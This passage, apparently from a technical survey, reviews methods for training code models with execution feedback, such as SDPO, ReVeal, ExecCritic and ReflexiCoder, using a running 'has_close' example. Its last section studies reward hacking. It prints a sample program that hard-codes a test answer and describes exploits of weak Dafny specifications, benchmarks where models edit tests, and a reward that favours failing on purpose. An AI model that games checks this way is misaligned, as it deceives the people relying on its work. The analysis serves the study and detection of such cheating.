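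Most training methods in the last two sections put the error message in the prompt, but their updates depend on a numerical reward. A pass-or-fail reward gives a `has_close` program with a missing colon the same score as one that compares only neighbours. If every program in a GRPO group fails, the model learns nothing from any of them, even when each failure produced a message that points to the fault.

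### How SDPO works

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) uses the error message directly in the training update. Its method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), is a form of *self-distillation*, which trains a model to predict, without the feedback, what it would have written with it. The same model serves as student and teacher. The student gets only the problem, while the teacher also gets the feedback.

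1. The student writes eight programs for a problem.
2. The system runs them on the public tests and collects the output, such as a division-by-zero error with its line number and the input that caused it.
3. The teacher gets the problem and the feedback, but it doesn't write a new program. It goes through the student's program and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token.
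4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

The loss is:

L = Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ)

pₜ is the student's probability distribution for the token at position t, and qₜ is the teacher's. Both depend on the problem and the program up to that point, and qₜ also depends on the feedback. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v)), sums over all tokens v and is zero when the two distributions are the same. The update changes only the student's side, because otherwise training could also reduce the loss by making the teacher ignore the feedback.

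Suppose the student wrote the neighbours-only version of `has_close`, and the feedback contains the failing test on [1, 5, 1.2]. These are invented probabilities for the first token in the body of the function. The advantage of each token is log(q / p):

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `for` | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.85 |
| `values` | 0.20 | 0.60 | +1.10 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

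This position adds about 0.37 to the loss. The update makes `for` less likely and `values`, which begins the sorting line, more likely, even though the student never wrote `values` there. The correct version also needs the later line `if abs(left - right) < limit`, so the two distributions should nearly agree there and the advantages should be close to zero.

In a real example with Qwen3-8B, the task was to return all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The teacher's predictions differed from the student's mainly on the few tokens that set the end of the range. The teacher had no correct program to compare with.

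SDPO needs little extra computation, because scoring an existing program is much faster than writing a new one. But the teacher shares the student's weights, so it changes during training. When Hübotter and colleagues let it change freely, training eventually broke down. The best accuracy in those runs was 36.1%, compared with 48.8% for a frozen teacher and 49.3% for one that followed the student slowly.

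### Results on LiveCodeBench

SDPO is meant to train a different skill from repair, which RLEF trains. A model trained with SDPO is given only the problem and scored on the share of its first programs that pass. That score could rise without the model getting any better at repair, so repair has to be tested separately.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode turned off, on 131 contest problems from LiveCodeBench v6. The public tests were a random half of the tests that scored the final programs. These are the average results of three training runs after 80 steps, except for the untrained model:

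| Training | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| GRPO, updating only the most uncertain tokens | 37.8% |
| GSPO, a variant of GRPO | 40.1% |
| CISPO, another variant | 41.2% |
| GRPO | 41.2% |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's successful programs | 42.7% |
| SDPO | 48.8% |

SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many generated programs. The fine-tuning baseline needed twice as many programs as SDPO for the same number of steps because its teacher generated new programs from prompts that included the feedback.

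Hübotter and colleagues appear to have trained and scored the models on the same 131 problems, so the scores measure how well each method learned to solve those problems, not how well the model would do on new ones. This applies to all the trained models, so the comparison between methods is still fair. They also compare SDPO with Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 40.5% on the public leaderboard, but that model had not been trained on these problems using their tests.

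SDPO's gain over GRPO depended on model size. It was small for Qwen3-0.6B, and SDPO did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. Weak models apparently can't identify the wrong tokens from the error message. Adding GRPO's advantages to SDPO's helped the 0.6B model but slightly hurt the 8B one.

### How much the message contributes

The teacher's prompt often contains something more useful than an error message. If another of the eight programs passed, the prompt includes it as a correct solution. Hübotter and colleagues separated the two kinds of information in 60-step runs. The middle column shows how often the untrained teacher solved the problem when it wrote its own program.

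| Added to the teacher's prompt | Teacher before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|
| Test and error output | 32.5% | 39.9% |
| A correct program from the group | 42.4% | 42.6% |
| Both | 42.5% | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed program | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The student reached 39.9% with the output alone, slightly below GRPO's 41.2% after 80 steps, so the error text by itself wasn't clearly better than a pass-or-fail reward. Adding the error text to the correct programs raised the score by 5.7 points.

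The published prompt template includes the error output only when no program in the group has passed. If the experiment followed that template, the 5.7 points came from problems on which all eight programs failed, which GRPO can't learn from. But the experiment had no placebo condition, such as a fixed notice that the program was wrong. That notice would also have changed the teacher's probabilities on those problems, so the gain may not depend on the details in the error messages.

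The last row is another case of anchoring. When the teacher's prompt included the student's failed program, the teacher's program produced the same test output as the student's in 30% of cases, compared with 10% when the prompt left it out. The student trained by that teacher also produced less varied programs.

SDPO can work without any error messages. On science questions and tool use, where the teacher saw only correct answers from the same group, SDPO averaged about 70%, compared with about 67% for GRPO.

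### Training on one unsolved problem

Hübotter and colleagues also used SDPO on single problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solved. The model wrote 16 programs, updated its weights using the feedback, and tried again. They compared this with blind resampling and with a loop that kept the earlier feedback in the prompt. Each method could write up to 2,750 programs per problem, with five runs for SDPO and the loop. These are the chances of finding at least one correct program:

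| Problems | Blind resampling | Feedback in the prompt | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 hard problems | 72.3% | 68.4% | 78% |
| The 9 hardest of them | 41.5% | 35.6% | 53.2% |

Putting the feedback in the prompt was again no better than blind resampling, even though this loop left out the failed programs that had made prompting worse. Training on the feedback did better than both.

The abstract reports that SDPO needed a third as many attempts, but this holds only when each method had a 22% chance of having solved one of the hardest problems. Across all 19 problems, SDPO needed an average of 894 programs to find a solution and blind resampling needed 1,145, counting each failed run as 2,750 programs. Blind resampling was faster on eight of the problems, though sometimes only slightly.

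A pass-or-fail reward provides no signal before the first success, but SDPO could still learn from the messages. At the start, the teacher never solved 15 of the 19 problems, so its scores could be useful even when it couldn't write a correct program. This experiment didn't include a placebo either.

### Training on the revised answer

SDPO scores the failed attempt. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, instead have the model write a second answer with the feedback in view, and then train it to give that answer to the original prompt. The advantage of a revised answer is:

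A = reward of the revised answer − average reward of the first answers

The choice of baseline can determine whether the model learns from its revised answers. Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and after feedback all eight revised answers are right. Subtracting the average score of the revised answers, as GRPO would, makes every advantage zero. Subtracting the average score of the first answers gives each revised answer an advantage of 0.75, so the model can still learn from them.

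A second version trains the model to predict the feedback text, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts. Predicting the feedback gives the model practice at recognizing what is wrong with an answer, though it doesn't directly teach the model to write a better one.

The experiments covered puzzles, mathematics and creative writing, but no code. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and the much larger Qwen3-235B wrote the critiques. These are the shares of correct first answers, without feedback, on a logic puzzle about liars and on a set of mathematics problems:

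| Training | Knights and Knaves | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 37.6% |
| GRPO on single attempts | 37.3% | 52.6% |
| GRPO on two attempts with feedback | 35.2% | 52.3% |
| Training on revised answers | 80.2% | 54.8% |
| Predicting the critique | 88.0% | 56.7% |

On these two tasks, training over two attempts with feedback improved first answers no more than training on single attempts did. But on another puzzle it raised the score from 12.5% to 95.0%, so the two skills can improve together.

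Song and colleagues also trained on revised answers after replacing each critique with a sentence stating only that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. This worked less well on both tasks, so the content of the critiques mattered. But a critic model about 30 times the size of the student can add its own knowledge of the solution, which a Python interpreter can't do.

Song and colleagues designed the method for feedback, such as human criticism, that is unavailable when the model is in use. A coding model can usually run its program again, so a better first attempt mainly saves time.

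### A signal from pass or fail alone

*Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gets token-by-token scores without any error text. The feedback is one of two fixed sentences, depending on whether the answer was right.

In the first phase, the model learns to revise. It writes several answers to each problem. The prompt then continues with "Wait, this response is not correct, let me start over" if the answer is wrong, or with a request to rephrase it if the answer is right. The researchers keep about 6,000 revisions that end in a correct answer. They fine-tune the model to write both the revision alone and the whole sequence of first answer, added sentence and revision.

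The second phase resembles SDPO. The model writes one answer per problem. A frozen copy of the model from the first phase is given the complete answer and the fixed sentence, and scores each token. The model then learns to match those scores without being given either.

These are the average percentages of coding problems solved over eight samples:

| Training | Qwen3-4B, Codeforces | Qwen3-4B, LiveCodeBench | Olmo-3-7B, Codeforces | Olmo-3-7B, LiveCodeBench |
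|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0 | 61.8 | 31.7 | 32.4 |
| GRPO | 52.2 | 62.6 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| Fine-tuning on its own correct answers | 50.9 | 68.0 | 39.2 | 49.4 |
| First phase | 52.7 | 74.4 | 42.8 | 59.6 |
| Both phases | 56.1 | 82.6 | 43.5 | 57.8 |

The first phase produced most of the gain for Olmo and more than half of it for Qwen. Part of that gain comes from the model learning to revise within a single response, where it stops, labels its answer wrong and starts again. The second phase roughly halved the length of the responses, and for Qwen it also raised accuracy. This phase did little without the first, because the untrained model was poor at revising. The comparison allowed only one pass through the problems, so GRPO might have done better with more training.

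He et al. also found that in wrong answers, the two copies disagreed mostly on a small share of the tokens, which in one example belonged to the faulty step in the argument. The scoring copy was told only that the answer was wrong, so it must have found the fault by rereading the answer. SDPO's scores are also concentrated on a few tokens, but that pattern alone can't show that the teacher relied on the error message.

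### No gain from feedback on KernelBench

A more direct test comes from Barnes (2026), in *Surprisal-Guided Selection*, a paper mainly about choosing among sampled programs. An appendix compares two versions of SDPO on KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors. In one version, the teacher's prompt included execution feedback: whether the program compiled and was correct, how fast it ran, and any error traces. The other version used the prompt alone. The score is the share of programs that were both correct and faster than the reference:

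| Teacher | Seed 42 | Seed 43 | Seed 44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With execution feedback | 35.6% | 18.8% | 24.4% | 26.3% |
| Prompt only | 38.8% | 23.8% | 28.8% | 30.4% |

The prompt-only version scored 3 to 5 points higher in all three runs, each with a different random seed, but the experiment covered only five tasks from the benchmark's easiest level. Barnes doesn't specify what the prompt-only teacher saw, so the two versions may have differed in more than the feedback.

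The set-up was also far from the one in which SDPO had worked:

| | Hübotter and colleagues | Barnes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B, training only a small added set of weights |
| Earlier training on the benchmark | None | GRPO on 80 other tasks |
| Training | 80 steps on 131 problems | 320 sampled programs for 5 tasks |
| Tokens scored at each position | The most likely ones | Only the one in the program |
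| Goal | A correct program | A correct program that is also faster |

Barnes's model wrote correct programs 98.4% of the time by the end of its earlier training, so most of the feedback was probably about speed. A running time doesn't point to a faulty line the way an error message can. Barnes suggests that the feedback was redundant because measured speed already gives a detailed reward, and that a model this large may learn little from error traces.

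Neither version seems to have taught the model much. Without the extra training, programs sampled from the same model met the goal 39.8% of the time, more often than after either version of SDPO. Training with GRPO on the five tasks also lowered the score, to 30.6%. The result is therefore weak evidence about error messages in general, because brief further training didn't help in this setting with or without them.

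### Feedback from the wrong problem

If the teacher's extra information helps because it fits the problem, information from a different problem should be useless or harmful. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Shrestha and Tessier, 2026) tested this with worked solutions to mathematics and science problems. As in SDPO, the student wrote an answer from the problem alone, and the teacher, a copy of the same model, scored it with extra text in its prompt. That text was either the correct solution or the solution to another problem.

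These are the results for Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics, with the long reasoning mode off for both student and teacher:

| Solution in the teacher's prompt | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 84.7% | 25.0% | 19.7% | 13.1% |
| Correct solution | 91.5% | 66.7% | 49.2% | 30.6% |
| Solution to another problem | 94.4% | 71.9% | 61.7% | 42.2% |

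The wrong solution produced a larger gain than the correct one on all four benchmarks. The 4B and 1.7B models also did better with the wrong solution on the three competition sets (AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025). After training on science, the 8B model averaged 53.3% with the correct solution and 53.7% with the wrong one, both barely above the 52.8% it scored before training.

One possible explanation is that the student recovered an ability it already had. Qwen3 can reason at length, but the student had that mode turned off, and almost any scoring by the teacher might have moved it back towards careful reasoning. The student's predictions shifted more towards those of the long reasoning mode than in the direction set by the correct solution. But contexts built from other problems produced much the same pattern, so Shrestha and Tessier do not treat this shift as proof.

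The correct solution sometimes helped. When the teacher had its reasoning mode on, the 4B and 1.7B students did better on several mathematics competitions if the teacher was also given the correct solution. The 8B student gained no consistent advantage, and the 1.7B student did better on science when the teacher was not given the solution.

SDPO's main experiment also used Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off, so some of the rise from 27.9% to 48.8% could be recovered ability. But GRPO started from the same model and gained much less. On science questions and tool use, SDPO's answers were only about a third as long as GRPO's, which doesn't look like a return to long reasoning.

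Shrestha and Tessier trained each model only once per condition and did not test code. A worked solution also differs from an error message, which describes one particular attempt. Gehring and colleagues swapped in messages from unrelated problems, but only after training their RLEF models. Training a model with SDPO on error messages from the wrong problem would show directly how much of the training signal depends on the right message, but neither Hübotter and colleagues nor Barnes did this.

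## What if the model must write its own tests?

A model that writes its own tests can improve its programs over many attempts, but bad tests can be worse than none. Training makes the tests more reliable, mainly by checking them against a correct solution that is available only during training.

The methods in the last three sections mostly rely on tests that someone else wrote. But users who ask for a new function rarely supply tests, and bug reports often describe the fault only in words.

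### Two ways a test can mislead

A test pairs an input with an expected output. When a model writes both, the expected output is only its prediction of what a correct program would return. If the program returns something else, either the program or the test could be wrong. Here are four tests that a model might write for `has_close`:

| Input and expected output | Is the test right? | Neighbours-only program | Sorting program |
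|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 5, 1.2], 0.5 → True | Yes | Fails | Passes |
| [1, 1.2, 3], 0.5 → True | Yes | Passes | Passes |
| [1, 2], 1 → True | No | Fails | Fails |
| [1, 5, 1.2], 0.5 → False | No | Passes | Fails |

The test on [1, 1.2, 3] is right but too weak, so the faulty neighbours-only program passes it and the loop stops without another attempt to fix the fault. This error is a *false acceptance*, and it is how Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score on MBPP.

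The test on [1, 2] has the wrong expected answer. The two numbers differ by exactly the limit of 1, and the task asks for pairs that differ by less than the limit. The test therefore rejects the correct sorting program, which is a *false rejection*. The next attempt starts from a misleading message, and the easiest way to pass the test is to change `<` to `<=`, which makes the program wrong.

The last test contains both errors. A model might write it after misreading the task as a question about neighbours. Its program would then pass the test because both contain the same mistake.

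### ReVeal: rewarding programs and tests

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, DAPO-Qwen-32B, to alternate between writing a program and writing tests for it. Python runs the program on the tests, and the results are added to the prompt for the next turn. The model is prompted to copy any sample tests from the problem statement, so it doesn't have to invent every test.

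Training uses three kinds of reward:

- **Final result:** 5 times the share of hidden tests that the last program passes, plus 1 for correct formatting or minus 1 for incorrect formatting.
- **Programs:** 5 times the share of hidden tests passed for the first program, and the change in that score for each later one.
- **Tests:** the share of the model's tests that a reference solution passes.

The final reward counts towards every step. A program's own reward also counts towards the tests just before it, because they may have exposed the fault that the program fixes. Suppose the first program passes 40% of the hidden tests and the second passes them all:

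| Step | Result | Own reward | From the next program | Final reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First program | Passes 40% | 2 | None | 6 | 8 |
| First tests | 3 of 4 are right | 0.75 | 3 | 6 | 9.75 |
| Second program | Passes all | 3 | None | 6 | 9 |
| Second tests | 4 of 4 are right | 1 | None | 6 | 7 |

As in RLEF, the update subtracts a value function's estimate from each total.

The model could try to earn reward by writing tests that its own program is sure to pass. ReVeal prevents this by scoring the tests on whether the reference solution passes them. The test that expects False for [1, 5, 1.2] would earn nothing, even though the neighbours-only program passes it. ReVeal also never counts the reward for tests towards the program before them, so a bad program gets no credit for the good tests that follow it.

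These rules don't penalize easy tests. The test on [1, 1.2, 3] earns full reward for being correct, even though it misses the fault. The incentive to write a harder test comes from the next program's reward, since the model is more likely to fix a fault that a test has exposed.

Adding only the reward for tests to the final reward raised the score after eight turns by 0.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 0.4 on CodeContests. Adding only the reward for programs raised it by 1.9 and 0.8 points, and adding both raised it by 1.6 and 3.0.

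The share of correct tests rose from about 50% early in training to nearly 88%. During training, the system uses the reference solution to identify wrong tests, but after training it treats every test as correct. If 12% of tests were wrong at random, a set of five would contain at least one wrong test 47% of the time. Yet Jin and colleagues report that none of the model's correct first programs had become wrong after 25 turns. The wrong tests may occur mostly on problems the model can't solve.

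### Gains beyond the training length

Training allowed at most three turns, but the model kept improving when it had more. On LiveCodeBench, its score rose from 34.8% after one turn to 36.7% after three and 38.7% after 25. On CodeContests, it rose from 22.3% after one turn to 33.6% after 25.

A model may not need multi-turn training to benefit from extra turns. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with one turn gained 4.4 points on LiveCodeBench when given eight turns, while one trained with three turns gained 3.9. The model trained with three turns scored higher overall.

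Jin and colleagues also had different models write the programs and the tests. These are the percentages of LiveCodeBench problems solved:

| Programs by | Tests by | After 1 turn | After 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | Untrained model | 28.4 | 31.8 |
| Model trained on single attempts | The same model | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| Untrained model | ReVeal | 29.0 | 33.8 |
| ReVeal | Untrained model | 34.6 | 36.8 |
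| ReVeal | ReVeal | 34.8 | 37.7 |

The loop added 3.4 points for the untrained model and 2.9 for ReVeal, so ReVeal's lead came from better first programs. Tests written by the trained model still raised the final score by 2.0 points when the untrained model wrote the programs and by 0.9 when ReVeal did.

It is unclear whether the loop beats blind resampling. ReVeal did better than the other models when each could draw up to 128 samples, but each ReVeal sample could contain ten programs. A fairer comparison would let the same model write 25 programs from scratch and use its own tests to choose one.

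### ExecCritic: a separate tester and repairer

An agent that fixes bugs in a whole software project can also overlook the same case in both its patch and its test. *EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) therefore trained two copies of the 35-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one as a tester and one as a repairer. The tester writes a test from the bug report and the original code, without seeing any patch. The repairer sees the test's output but cannot read or change the test. It can revise its patch up to five times, and the system submits the first version that passes.

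In one case from the web framework Django, a function had to reject arguments of the wrong type. The first patch skipped the check for an empty list, because Python treats an empty list as false in a condition. The tester had written a test with an empty list, which failed, so the repairer changed the condition to skip the check only when the argument was None.

Separate roles don't guarantee independent errors. Both copies start from the same model and can misread a bug report in the same way.

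During training, the system scores each test by running it on three kinds of code:

1. **The original code.** The test must fail, or it hasn't detected the bug.
2. **The reference fix.** The test must pass, or it demands the wrong behaviour.
3. **Up to eight candidate patches.** The official tests have already labelled these as right or wrong. The score is the average of two shares: the right patches that the new test accepts and the wrong ones that it rejects.

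If the neighbours-only `has_close` were the original code and the sorting version the reference fix, the weak test on [1, 1.2, 3] would fail the first check, and the wrong test on [1, 2] would pass it but fail the second. A test that accepts every right patch and rejects three of four wrong ones scores (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875 on the candidates.

A test that passes the first two checks earns a reward of 1 for a perfect candidate score, 0.5 for a score of at least 0.8, and 0.2 for anything lower. A test that fails either check earns 0, and failing to submit a valid test carries a penalty of 0.2.

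When the model is in use, only the first check is possible. The original code fails the wrong test on [1, 2] too, so that test would reach the repairer.

The untrained tester produced a test that passed the first two checks for 22.2% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Fine-tuning on 5,000 examples from another model raised this to 39.6%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 62.2%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 87.8% without this training.

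### Bad tests can make repair worse

Tao and colleagues then compared tests from different sources, using the same repair loop. The table shows the share of issues resolved, averaged over three runs:

| Source of the test | Untrained repairer | Trained repairer |
|---|---|---|
| No test, first patch only | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Untrained tester | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Trained tester | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.3% | 73.5% |
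| Official tests | 69.4% | 77.6% |

Tests from the untrained tester lowered both repairers' scores by about 4 points. The likely cause is false rejection, which led the repairers to break patches that already worked. False acceptance can't explain the drop, because accepting the first patch gives the same result as having no test.

Switching the source of the test changed the untrained repairer's score by up to 12 points, so the quality of feedback mattered. The experiment doesn't show how much of the change came from the repairer using the test's output and how much came from the test determining when the loop stops.

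The two trained copies together scored 11.4 points higher than the untrained repairer without tests. Better first patches account for 7.1 of those points and the loop for 4.3. Tao and colleagues note that the full system also used more computation, but did not compare it with fresh attempts.

Without special training, GPT-5.6 Sol improved its score from 81.5% to 85.7% by using its own tests. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, its own tests raised the score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while official tests raised it to 73.4%. Issues in that set usually require several changes in behaviour, but each generated test covers just one.

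### Training on manufactured mistakes

ExecCritic's tester learns from wrong patches that models happened to write. The method in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* also creates wrong patches deliberately. It trains one model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, to write both the patch and the test.

Before training, this model gained nothing from checking its own work. It resolved 37.8% of SWE-bench Verified issues in a single attempt, and 36.8% when it reviewed each patch up to three times and could run tests during the reviews. Between 78% and 85% of the reviews changed no code.

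During reinforcement learning, the system makes faulty variants of each patch the model writes. Fixed rules change details such as a boundary or a value, and a second model writes subtler variants. The system keeps only those that fail the official tests and adds failed patches from other rollouts. The model's test then has to detect these faulty patches through a failed assertion, and a crash doesn't count.

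For `has_close`, one variant might replace `<` with `<=`. A test that expects False for [1, 2] with a limit of 1 would detect it.

The reward for the test is:

R = share of wrong patches detected + 0.5 if it detects them all − penalty

The penalty is 0.5 if the model's wrong patch passes the test it wrote and 0.25 if its correct patch fails that test. A correct patch earns a separate reward of 3, so the model can't make up for a wrong patch by writing a good test.

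The penalty for rejecting a correct patch looks too small. Under this formula, a test that always fails would detect every wrong patch and still earn 1.25 out of 1.5 when the model's patch is correct. The trained model did not learn to write such tests. On a fixed set of patches, it accepted 80% of the correct ones, up from 72% before reinforcement learning.

The trained model rejected fewer wrong patches when the errors were less familiar:

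| Source of the wrong patches | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Editing rules used in training | 91% |
| Editing rules not used in training | 84% |
| A model not used in training | 79% |
| Real mistakes by other systems | 74% |

The figure for real mistakes rose 12 points after reinforcement learning, so some of the skill learned on artificial errors carried over. The model also accepted 78% of correct patches that differed from the reference fix.

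Tests with these rates can still accept more incorrect patches than correct ones. If only 10 of 100 patches are correct, a test that accepts 78% of correct patches and rejects 74% of incorrect ones accepts about 8 correct patches and 23 incorrect ones. In the held-out evaluation, 41.7% of accepted patches were correct, up from 26.8% before reinforcement learning.

Training on tests also seems to have improved the patches. On 270 issues left out of training, the share resolved in one attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct patches reached 39.6%, or about nine fewer issues. When the model made eight attempts and used its tests to choose one, its score rose from 38.5% to 50.5%.

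### ReflexiCoder: correction without running code

*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to correct its own code without needing tests after training. In a single response, the model writes a program, reviews it in words and writes a revised version. During training, the system runs every version on tests to calculate the reward but never shows the model the results.

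The reward depends on the format, the final program and the improvement between versions. These are the totals for one revision, calculated from the published formula and settings:

| First program | Revised program | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all tests | Passes all tests | 2.51 |
| Passes none | Passes all tests | 3.75 |
| Passes none | Passes none | 0.75 |
| Passes all tests | Passes none | −0.25 |

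Under Jiang and colleagues' reward, as with CoCoS, a response earns more by failing first and then succeeding than by getting the first program right, although they argue the opposite. Failing on purpose would raise the expected reward if the model could fix more than about 59% of those failures, which should be easy if it introduced the bugs itself.

The trained model can also answer without reviewing its program, if the prompt leaves out the instruction to do so. These are the percentages of problems solved:

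| Benchmark | Before training | Trained, no review | Trained, with review |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0 | 94.5 | 95.7 |
| MBPP | 70.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8 | 52.2 | 54.1 |
| Codeforces | 23.7 | 37.3 | 37.7 |

Most of the improvement appears without any review, and adding review raises scores by only 0.2 to 1.9 points. Even that gain may not come from corrections, because the two modes use different prompts and may start from different first programs. So we can't tell from the scores how many faults the reviews fixed, or whether the model sometimes failed on purpose.

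The model reviewed its program once on all 164 HumanEval problems and on 1,139 of 1,140 BigCodeBench problems. It evidently didn't review programs again when they still had faults. The reward favours short responses, and Jiang and colleagues expect later reviews to mainly address things like readability and style.

### What can a model know about its errors?

To recognize a wrong answer, a model needs to know what its program returns and what it should return. The methods get these two facts from different places:

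| Method | What the program returns | What it should return |
|---|---|---|
| ReflexiCoder | The model's own prediction | The model's own prediction |
| ReVeal | A real run | The model's own prediction, or a sample test |
| ExecCritic | A real run | Another copy's prediction |
| RLEF | A real run | A supplied test |

A model that doesn't run its code can still find faults that are visible in the text. In one published example, ReflexiCoder's first program allowed equal values where the problem required strictly increasing ones, and its review caught the mistake. Both the requirement and the faulty comparison were in the prompt, so careful rereading was enough. Training can also teach a model which mistakes it tends to make.

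But a model can't tell from a general tendency whether a particular program contains a mistake. It has to simulate the run, and small errors add up over many steps. It also can't work out facts missing from both its prompt and its training, such as how an unfamiliar version of a library behaves or how long a program takes on a particular machine. A real run can supply those facts even when the model's tests are poor, because detecting a crash or a timeout doesn't require an expected output.

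Running code doesn't help if the model has misunderstood the task, because its tests will contain the same mistake as its program. The model needs outside information, such as a sample test or an answer from the user, to discover the mistake.

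## When does training reward the wrong program?

Training rewards the wrong program when it passes the check without doing the task. Feedback that shows expected outputs makes this easy, because the model can copy the answer from the last error message. Hidden tests stop most copying, but they can't detect whether the model wrote a solution or found an existing one. A weak check will also pass a wrong program, no matter how strictly it is applied.

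In the `has_close` example, the feedback says that [1, 5, 1.2] should return True. This second attempt uses that answer without fixing the fault:

```python
def has_close(values, limit):
    if values == [1, 5, 1.2]:
        return True
    for left, right in zip(values, values[1:]):
        if abs(left - right) < limit:
            return True
    return False
```

The program passes the public test, so without hidden tests it would earn as much reward as a program that sorts the list. Copying one value is often enough to pass, because many of the evaluation problems Gehring and colleagues used have only one public test.

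The copy fails a hidden test on [2, 7, 2.1] with a limit of 0.5, returning False when the right answer is True. Without that test, the copy would pass if every other hidden list had its close pair side by side. It would also earn the Fixer's first-round reward, since it passes the test that had failed and breaks nothing that worked.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B solve CodeContests problems in up to three turns, with a prompt that explicitly allowed copying from the visible tests. GPT-5.4 then classified the results. The 12 hidden tests caught all but 150 of the 16,490 programs that had passed the visible tests by hard-coding outputs or recognizing inputs.

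Failing a hidden test doesn't prove that a model cheated, though, so hidden tests are better for withholding reward than for identifying cheats. GPT-5.4 classified another 8,354 programs that passed the visible tests as honest but wrong. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore counts a program as a cheat only if a monitoring model finds copied test values or hard-coded answers in it. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found that a model judge detected clear cases well and that adding held-out tests barely improved detection.

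### Weak specifications in Dafny

Tests check only a few inputs, whereas in the programming language Dafny, an automatic verifier tries to prove that a program meets its formal specification for every valid input. A program can no longer pass by copying one expected value, but a wrong program can still pass if the specification is weak.

In the master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 618 Dafny problems based on APPS. The model wrote eight programs per problem, each in a single attempt with no feedback in the prompt. A program received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it changed the specification or used a command that bypasses the proof.

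The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. Because the reward includes partial credit, that peak means between 53% and 58% of the programs passed verification. By the end of training, the held-out reward had fallen to 0.539 while the training reward had reached 0.752, a sign of overfitting.

Tan then inspected the programs for five held-out problems, the only ones logged at each checkpoint. One problem, Cowbell Packing, had this specification, shown with added comments. The model supplied the line between the braces:

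```dafny
method solve(n: int, k: int, L: seq<int>)  // the inputs
  returns (result: int)  // the output
  requires ValidInput(n, k, L)  // limits the inputs
  ensures result >= 0  // what the verifier has to prove
{
  result := 0;
}
```

The `ensures` line asks only for a number that isn't negative, so returning zero every time earns full reward.

In another problem, Farm-area, the prompt contained a helper function that already computed the answer:

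```dafny
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int  // the helper
  requires ValidFarmDimensions(a, b)  // limits its inputs
{
  a * b - a - b + 1  // the formula for the answer
}

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)  // the task
  requires ValidFarmDimensions(a, b)  // same limits
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)  // must match the helper
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
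}
```

Again the model wrote only the last assignment. Neither program touched the specification, so the check for tampering had nothing to reject.

A single ordinary test with a nonzero answer would expose the Cowbell program as wrong, but the Farm-area program would pass such tests, because it is correct if the helper is. Rewarding it teaches the model to call a supplied function, which is sensible programming but gives no practice at working out an algorithm.

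Five problems are too few to show how much of the 0.581 came from such shortcuts. The run also used only single attempts, so it shows what a weak check can reward but not what a model learns from reading error messages.

### Filtering the tasks

Tan dealt with the flawed tasks by removing them. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the Dafny problems in a wider benchmark for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution the specification gave away. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 problems, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS. This suggests that flaws were common in the APPS problems, although the filter also removed problems for being too easy.

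Training then became much harder. The held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by step 150. The training reward fell too, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting doesn't explain the decline. The new run also used problems from more sources and a different output format, so the gap between 0.581 and 0.247 doesn't measure how much of the earlier reward came from exploits.

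Filtering has a cost because GRPO learns from a problem only when some samples succeed and others fail. If each of K samples succeeds with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is:

1 − pᴷ − (1 − p)ᴷ

If each sample has a 50% chance of passing, a group of eight has a 99% chance of containing both passes and failures. If each has a 1% chance, that falls to 8%. Removing easy and exploitable problems makes the reward more reliable but leaves fewer groups to learn from. Tan's later multi-turn run scored higher on the filtered tasks, though it used a larger model.

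### Exploits over several attempts

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured cheating directly by changing tests so that they contradicted the task description. For `has_close`, such a test might require False for [1, 1.2, 3] with a limit of 0.5. Models were told to follow the description and stop if a test was wrong, so any pass counted as cheating. They could usually read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on failures.

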